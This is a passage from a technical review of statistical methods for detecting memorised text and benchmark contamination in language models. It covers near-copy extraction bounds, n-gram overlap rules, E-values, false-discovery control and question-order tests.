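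Requiring a longer match does not help to identify the source. Lee and colleagues found one notice about downloading wallpaper 40,340 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. A copy of the whole notice would meet the 50-token minimum, but it could have come from any of those occurrences.

The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 2026 starts from a chosen false-positive rate, but it sets a threshold for the probability that the model gives to a passage. It therefore does not provide a minimum length for matches found by searching a corpus.

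### Joining broken matches

A model may reproduce a page almost perfectly but change a word in every other line, so that no unbroken run reaches 50 tokens. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, join such fragments before measuring their length. They find the longest run of words that the output shares with the book, then repeat the search in the text before and after it. All the fragments must therefore occur in the same order in both texts. Two rounds of joining and filtering follow:

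| Round | Largest gap between fragments | Largest difference between the gaps in the two texts | Minimum length after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| 2 | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

Only matching words count towards the length. In one example from *Frankenstein*, the procedure combined several fragments into a single match of 141 words. In an example from *The Da Vinci Code*, it discarded every fragment as too short. The match in the opening case has 28 matching tokens, or about 21 words, so it would pass the first round but not the second.

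Ahmed and colleagues chose these limits to be cautious, not to achieve a particular error rate, but the amount of evidence the rules require can be estimated. If random words agree one time in a hundred, 100 matching words provide 664 bits, from which we subtract an allowance for gaps. The first round permits seven combinations of gaps in the two texts between one matching word and the next, including no gap, which reduces the total by up to log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, per word. The wider gaps in the second round remove about 35 bits more over a 100-word match, leaving about 350. An E-value of 0.01 requires only about 40 bits when one book is compared with an output of similar length.

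The margin disappears if the matching words are very predictable. At about three bits per word, the allowance for gaps could cancel all the evidence in a match with a gap after nearly every word, but an unbroken 100-word match would still carry about 300 bits. The procedure gives both matches the same length. An alignment score would distinguish them because it subtracts points for every gap.

### Counting the near-copies a model might write

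When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can calculate how likely it is to reproduce a passage without waiting for it to do so. For an exact copy, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model. Near-copies are much harder to measure because there are so many. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper and colleagues consider a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 1,225 ways to choose two positions and about a billion ways to fill them with other tokens, so more than a trillion texts differ from the passage at no more than two positions. Insertions and deletions add more.

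This calculation is easy in the random-token model because changing one token does not affect the probability of the next. In a language model it does, so each near-copy needs its own calculation. Sampling avoids listing every near-copy, but it is slow. If near-copies have a total probability of 0.01, researchers need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Estimating a total probability of 0.001 reliably takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

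Cooper and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound with a version of beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. At each step, their program extends 20 partial continuations with each of the model's 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last step, it keeps all 800 continuations and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original passage. The total is a lower bound because it includes only some of the possible near-copies. Calculating it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

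The method works because a memorised passage must consist mostly of the model's most likely tokens. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would reduce a continuation's probability below 0.001, the minimum that Cooper and colleagues count as extraction. A 50-token continuation that meets this minimum can depart from the most likely token at most nine times, so beam search has a good chance of finding it.

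Accepting near-copies revealed more memorisation without producing many false positives. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the older model Llama 1 13B had a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact text, but at least a 72 per cent chance of producing a version within five edits. OLMo 2 32B had a probability of at least 0.001 of producing the exact text for 1.42 per cent of a sample of Wikipedia passages, and this share rose to 2.57 per cent when near-copies counted too. For 5,000 passages written after the model's training, the rate stayed close to zero.

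Many of the additional passages would have looked entirely unmemorised in a test for exact copies. Llama 2 70B met the minimum for 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero when the model chose from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. The differences were typically in spelling, punctuation and the spaces around a dash, perhaps because the model was trained on several editions.

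The lower bound is less useful for very unlikely passages. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues applied it to *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B. Accepting near-copies raised the share of the book that the model would reproduce within 100,000 attempts from 12.3 to 18.7 per cent. But at the much lower probability they required as evidence of memorisation, the near-copy method found only 51.5 per cent of the book, compared with 68.5 per cent for exact copies. The true figure for near-copies cannot be lower than that for exact copies, so the beam search must have missed many near-copies.

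A passage with a probability of 10^(−21) will never appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of producing it, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. They therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts and there is evidence that the model memorised it.

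### Evidence in court

Proof of memorisation does not by itself decide a copyright case. Stanford AI Lab notes that, on some interpretations, claims under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act require a copy "close to identical" to the original, which depends on how closely the texts agree, not on the E-value. It can also matter whether the copy could replace the original in the market. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* reports that in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria said market harm could count against a fair use defence, but that the plaintiffs had not demonstrated it. Cooper wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence. Cooper argues that even if every short match in that study came from memory, the fragments would be a poor substitute for the book, because a reader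 would need a copy of the book to pick them out and put them in order.

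## What a significant match says about benchmark contamination

When an investigator suspects benchmark contamination, the query is the whole benchmark, a fixed list of questions that are often only a sentence or two long. In many cases, only the developer can search the training data. People who call a benchmark contaminated usually mean that the questions leaked and that the model's score is too high, but an E-value can't show that the score is too high.

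Developers run the same searches to remove test questions before training. They lose almost nothing by deleting a web page that contains no test questions, so a rule with many false positives may suit them, but an outsider who accuses a developer of training on the test needs a much stricter rule.

### Overlap rules since GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an influential early rule. Before training, the researchers searched for runs of 13 words that the training data shared with any test set, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They cut out each shared run and a 200-character window around it, and deleted any document that the cuts split into more than ten pieces. At first they had deleted every document with a match, but that could remove a whole book because a test passage quoted one line from it.

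The researchers ignored runs that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. This rule crudely allows for predictable text, but it also misses any test question that more than ten websites have copied.

A bug made the filter miss long documents such as books, and retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers measured the remaining overlap afterwards. They labelled a benchmark item "dirty" if it shared even one run of words with the training text. They set the length of that run separately for each benchmark, usually between 8 and 13 words, depending on how short its items were.

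Later developers changed the length of the run and the amount of overlap they required. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit et al., 2024) lists many of these rules. For GPT-4, OpenAI checked three random 50-character strings from each item. For Llama 2, Meta looked for runs of at least ten tokens, allowed up to four substitutions, and classified each item by the share of its tokens in such runs.

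Rules still differ widely in 2026. *MiST* (2026), on cybersecurity models, keeps GPT-3's length of 13 and flags a training sample after one match. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and drops any training sample that contains at least half of them. *MeditronFO* (2026), on medical models, uses shared runs only to find candidates. It then aligns the two texts token by token and keeps the sample if they differ too much, so that samples aren't dropped for incidental overlaps.

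The procedure in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, most resembles BLAST. The software looks for a shared run of eight tokens and extends the match from it. Unusual wording adds more to the score than stock phrases do, and shorter items require a closer match. The developers removed every document with a score of at least 0.85, but that cut-off is a fixed number, not a limit on the expected number of chance matches.

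### Thirteen tokens under two chance models

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items of 60 tokens each, and the corpus has five trillion tokens. The search space is 60,000 × 5 trillion, or 3 × 10^17 pairs of positions. If two random tokens agree one time in a hundred, the probability of 13 agreements in a row is 10^(−26). The E-value of a 13-token match is then about 3 × 10^(−9), so one such match anywhere in the benchmark would rule out coincidence.

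At three bits per token, the probability that 13 tokens in a row agree by chance is 2^(−39), which gives about 550,000 expected chance matches, or 550 per item on average. These would be concentrated in items with stock wording, so some items might have none. A match can start at only 48 of the 60 positions in an item, which lowers both figures by a fifth but doesn't affect the conclusion. The 13-token rule is therefore either extremely strict or useless, depending on the chance model.

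The size of the corpus matters much less. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) warned that GPT-3's rule might produce more false positives in the newer model's training data, which was almost five times as large as GPT-3's. Raising the score threshold by 2.3 bits offsets a fivefold increase in chance matches, and at three bits per token that is less than one extra token.

### A cut-off for each item

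Instead of fixing a length, an investigator could score each matching passage with a reference model and calculate an E-value for the item. For a 60-token item and a passage of s bits, the E-value is at most

E = 60 × 5 trillion / 2^s

An E-value of 0.01 requires about 55 bits. The table shows how many bits per token each rule needs to reach that level, assuming four tokens make three words and one token is about four characters.

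| Rule | Least text that must match in a 60-token item | Bits needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 8 words | 11 tokens | 5.1 |
| One string of 50 characters | 12 or 13 tokens | 4.4 |
| One run of 13 words | 17 tokens | 3.2 |
| Half of 20 eight-word phrases | About 34 tokens | 1.6 |
| 85 per cent of the item | 51 tokens | 1.1 |

Rules that require a share of the item to match are much safer than rules that accept a single matching run, at least for items of this length. A fixed match length is also stricter for some benchmarks than for others. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) found that a reasonable length depends on how long a benchmark's items are. A cut-off in bits adjusts for this automatically.

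An investigator who wants to know what proportion of a benchmark has leaked can control the false discovery rate across its items. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires a P-value for each item, but the E-value can be used instead because P is never greater than E. With 1,000 items and a limit of 5 per cent false discoveries, the procedure accepts the r best items if the r-th has an E-value of at most 0.05r/1,000. The weakest accepted item must therefore score about 56 bits if 100 items pass, or about 60 if only five do. Keeping the chance of even one false match below 5 per cent would require a score of about 62 bits.

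At three bits per token, the choice of error rate changes the cut-off by only about two tokens, far less than the choice of chance model does.

Items written from the same template tend to match, or not match, together, which can invalidate the procedure. A more cautious version is valid for any dependence between items. It divides the 5 per cent by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, which adds about three bits to the cut-off.

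### Exact searches of the web

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made about 46 terabytes of text searchable, including the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a filtered web corpus) and three web crawls from early 2025. Its index is a compressed structure that biologists already use to search genomes, and it is 44 per cent of the size of the text.

They checked 24 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. For each item, they searched the corpus for every 50-character string that begins at the start of a word. They counted an item as dirty if at least 80 per cent of its strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five benchmarks.

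| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | First 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Benchmarks newer than the corpus can serve as controls for estimating the false-positive rate, which Xu and colleagues did not calculate. DCLM-baseline ends in 2022, before the release of GPQA, the 2024 questions of the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions). None of the 1,359 items in these benchmarks was dirty in DCLM-baseline, so the false-positive rate for questions of this kind is probably below about 0.2 per cent. The rate may be higher for MMLU, where many questions are shorter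 and more conventional, but coincidence could hardly explain why 27.7 per cent were dirty.

The search may also miss copies, because it is case-sensitive and requires every character to match. The rule looks up each string separately, so the strings of a dirty item could in principle come from different documents.

### Short items, shared sources and missing answers

Some benchmark items are too short for a match to be significant. Xu and colleagues found one question from a test of common sense, "Where do you buy vegetables?", in an unrelated jumble of dialogue. The question has about six tokens, counting the question mark. Even at six bits per token, a corpus of five trillion tokens should contain it about 70 times by chance. No cut-off can solve this, but the investigator can lengthen the query by adding the answer options. A match with a page that also lists "supermarket, fridge, refrigerator,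 cashier, vegetable garden" is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Longer items often include a passage from a public source. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a corpus that includes Wikipedia will match them even if it contains none of the questions. GPT-3's developers found a match for 8,898 of the 9,536 items in DROP, another reading test, but every matching document contained only the passage, which the test gives the model anyway. *Latxa* (2024), a report on models for Basque, found long overlaps with a test called QNLI, but a manual check found none of its answer labels. The E-value would correctly be tiny in all these cases, because the test passages and the matching training text do have a common source.

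A match with the question may not include the answer. Xu and colleagues had a language model examine the documents behind every dirty item:

| What the documents contained | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 1% | 3% |

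An investigator can score the question and the answer separately. *K2-Horizon* divides each item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, so that a document with only the question scores lower than one with the whole item. But a multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, which carries at most a few bits, too few for a significant E-value on its own. The evidence that the answer leaked is then its position next to a highly significant match with the question.

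### Paraphrased and translated items

A model can learn the answer to a test question from a rewritten version. A scored alignment tolerates a few changed words, but a thorough paraphrase may share no long run of text with the original, and a translation may share only names and numbers. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search will not find either. This limitation matters because developers now train on large amounts of text written by other models, and some of that text may be based on benchmark questions. About ten trillion of the tokens used to train the K2-Horizon models were synthetic.

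*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two open models, describes a search that can find such versions. For each training sample, the search shortlists benchmark questions that share wording with it or have a similar meaning according to an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers. A language model then classifies the sample as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or merely similar in style.

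To test the search, the developers altered questions from two benchmarks by methods ranging from typing errors to translation. They produced more than 10,000 altered versions and mixed them with a similar number of unrelated samples from the same fields. The judge identified 87.5 per cent of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 79.1 per cent of those from GPQA. It wrongly flagged one unrelated sample.

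The search removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 per cent of the real training data. They matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks the developers checked. The judge flagged about 3 per cent of the shortlisted pairs as severe contamination. If its false-positive rate on these pairs was one in 10,000, as in the test, only about 0.3 per cent of the flagged pairs were false positives. The proportion could be higher, because the shortlist contains the samples that most resemble a test question.

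No formula gives the chance distribution of a judge's verdicts, so this approach depends entirely on controls. It also makes contamination harder to distinguish from knowledge. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model can answer a factual question only if the fact was in its training data. A sentence that states the fact in other words may be what the developer wants the model to learn from.

### Whether overlap raises scores

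Researchers usually estimate the effect on scores by removing the matching items and seeing how far the score falls. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3's developers found matches for 526 of 1,838 questions. The model answered 89.9 per cent of these correctly, compared with 79.3 per cent of the others. Its overall score was 82.3 per cent, so the matching items raised it by three points.

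That calculation assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, which can be badly wrong. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 36.5 on the whole test but 29.5 on the items without a match, although the matching documents contained no questions or answers. The developers concluded that the few remaining items were probably a different mix of questions. Across all the benchmarks, they found no consistent effect.

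Singh and colleagues argued that such reports had underestimated contamination because their rules for flagging contaminated items missed too many cases. They compared four rules on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models together with their training data. Three of the rules add up all the matches in an item, while the fourth counts only the longest. They tried every possible cut-off and chose the one that gave the most statistically significant difference between the whole benchmark and the unflagged items.

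Under the longest-match rule, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant effect, compared with 33 to 37 under the other rules. Requiring more than eight tokens for an initial match, or more than one occurrence in the training data, made the rules miss items on which the models did unusually well. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval (a programming test), 25 on Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and at least ten on three other benchmarks. The Pythia models typically gained two to eight points.

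These are correlations, and the cut-offs were very low. For MMLU, the best cut-off for the Llama models was about 8 per cent of an item's tokens, or one run of eight tokens in a 100-token item. At three bits per token, any particular run of eight should occur by chance about 80,000 times in 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly the amount used to train the largest Llama model. Many items may therefore have been flagged because their wording is ordinary, which could also make them easier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that searching over unsuitable rules could favour those that pick out easy items, though they doubt that such a rule would work across many benchmarks. Choosing the best of many cut-offs also exaggerates significance unless the researchers correct for it.

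Retraining avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested whether contamination explained the success of a method for selecting training documents. The researchers deleted every document that shared a 13-gram with any of 303,139 benchmark items, which was 0.13 per cent of the 630 million documents in the corpus. They then repeated the selection and trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens. The method's advantage over random selection fell from 4.13 to 3.40 percentage points.

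The overlap could thus account for about 0.7 points of the original advantage, and some of that may be random variation between training runs. The experiment shows that most of the advantage did not depend on long exact matches. The paper goes further and concludes that contamination does not explain the gain, because a model trained without any overlap cannot have memorised the test items. That is too strong, since the filter leaves paraphrases in place, and Liu and colleagues' retrained models still completed some passages after the researchers had deleted every overlapping run of five tokens.

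*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with and without the flagged documents. Tests on small models may underestimate the effect. In Singh and colleagues' study, larger models gained more from the same overlap on about half of the benchmarks, except where they already scored too highly to improve much.

Deliberate contamination can raise benchmark scores substantially. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which Google's Gemini team further trained existing models on test material. Training on web pages with extracts from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, raised two models' scores by 4.9 and 8.2 points. Training on reformatted HumanEval problems raised another model's score by 14.6 points. This exposure was concentrated and came late in training, so stray copies in the original training data may have much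 less effect.

### Testing the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that needs neither the training data nor a model of ordinary language. Benchmarks usually circulate as a file with the questions in a fixed order. A model has no basis for predicting that question 18 follows question 17 unless it has seen the file. If it has memorised the file, it may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

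The null hypothesis is that the model is statistically independent of the test set. The test also assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that the benchmark's makers were equally likely to arrange them in any order. If both hold, the probability the model assigns to the published order has the same distribution as the probability it assigns to a random order. Stock phrases and famous quotations do not affect the comparison, because every order contains the same questions.

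The simplest version ranks the published order among shuffled ones, in the same way as a passage among control texts. It has the same drawback, since 100 shuffles cannot give a P-value below about 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into blocks, typically 50. For each block they calculate

d = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of d is above zero. The resulting P-values have no lower limit, but they are approximate and become accurate only with enough blocks.

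To measure how sensitive the test is, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, into which they had inserted ten test sets. Every P-value was below 10^(−10) for the seven sets inserted at least ten times. The P-values for the three sets inserted once were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

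Oren and colleagues then tested four public models from 2023 or earlier. The lowest P-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the easier ARC questions. They made 28 such comparisons, excluding MMLU, which they treated separately, so a Bonferroni correction raises that P-value to about 0.03. They considered this result borderline and found little evidence of widespread contamination. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same test to benchmarks in several languages.

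Exchangeability is guaranteed only if a benchmark's makers shuffled the questions before publishing them. MMLU consists of 57 files, and the test flagged 14 of them for one of two models that could not have seen the benchmark. The questions in those files may follow a natural sequence, such as the order of topics in a textbook. The researchers left these files out and urged future benchmark makers to shuffle their questions and say so.

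The test requires the probabilities that the model gives to long texts, which a commercial service may not reveal. It can detect only a model that has learned the questions in their published order, so it misses individual questions quoted on web pages, reshuffled copies, source passages, paraphrases and translations. A significant result shows that the model depends on the published list, but not that its score is too high.

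*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to a different question, whether someone has built a model from another developer's model. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models memorize recent documents slightly better than earlier ones. Under the null hypothesis that the suspected model or text is independent of the original training run, its resemblance to the training documents cannot depend on their random order.

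One version of the test divides the training data into consecutive portions and counts the runs of tokens that each portion shares with the suspected text. Common phrases are equally likely to fall in any portion, so they cannot produce a systematic trend towards later ones. This makes the chance model exact without having to estimate how predictable the text is. But the method requires the full training data in order and several hundred thousand tokens of output, and it does not test for benchmark contamination.

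Benchmark makers could measure score inflation directly by writing 2,000 questions, publishing a random 1,000 and keeping the rest secret. Before any leak, a model should do equally well on both halves, apart from chance. At an accuracy of about 70 per cent, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about two points, so an inflation of five points would usually stand out. The comparison would detect paraphrased and translated leaks as well as exact ones. It would not detect leaked source material that helps equally with both halves, and it would stop working if the secret questions became public.
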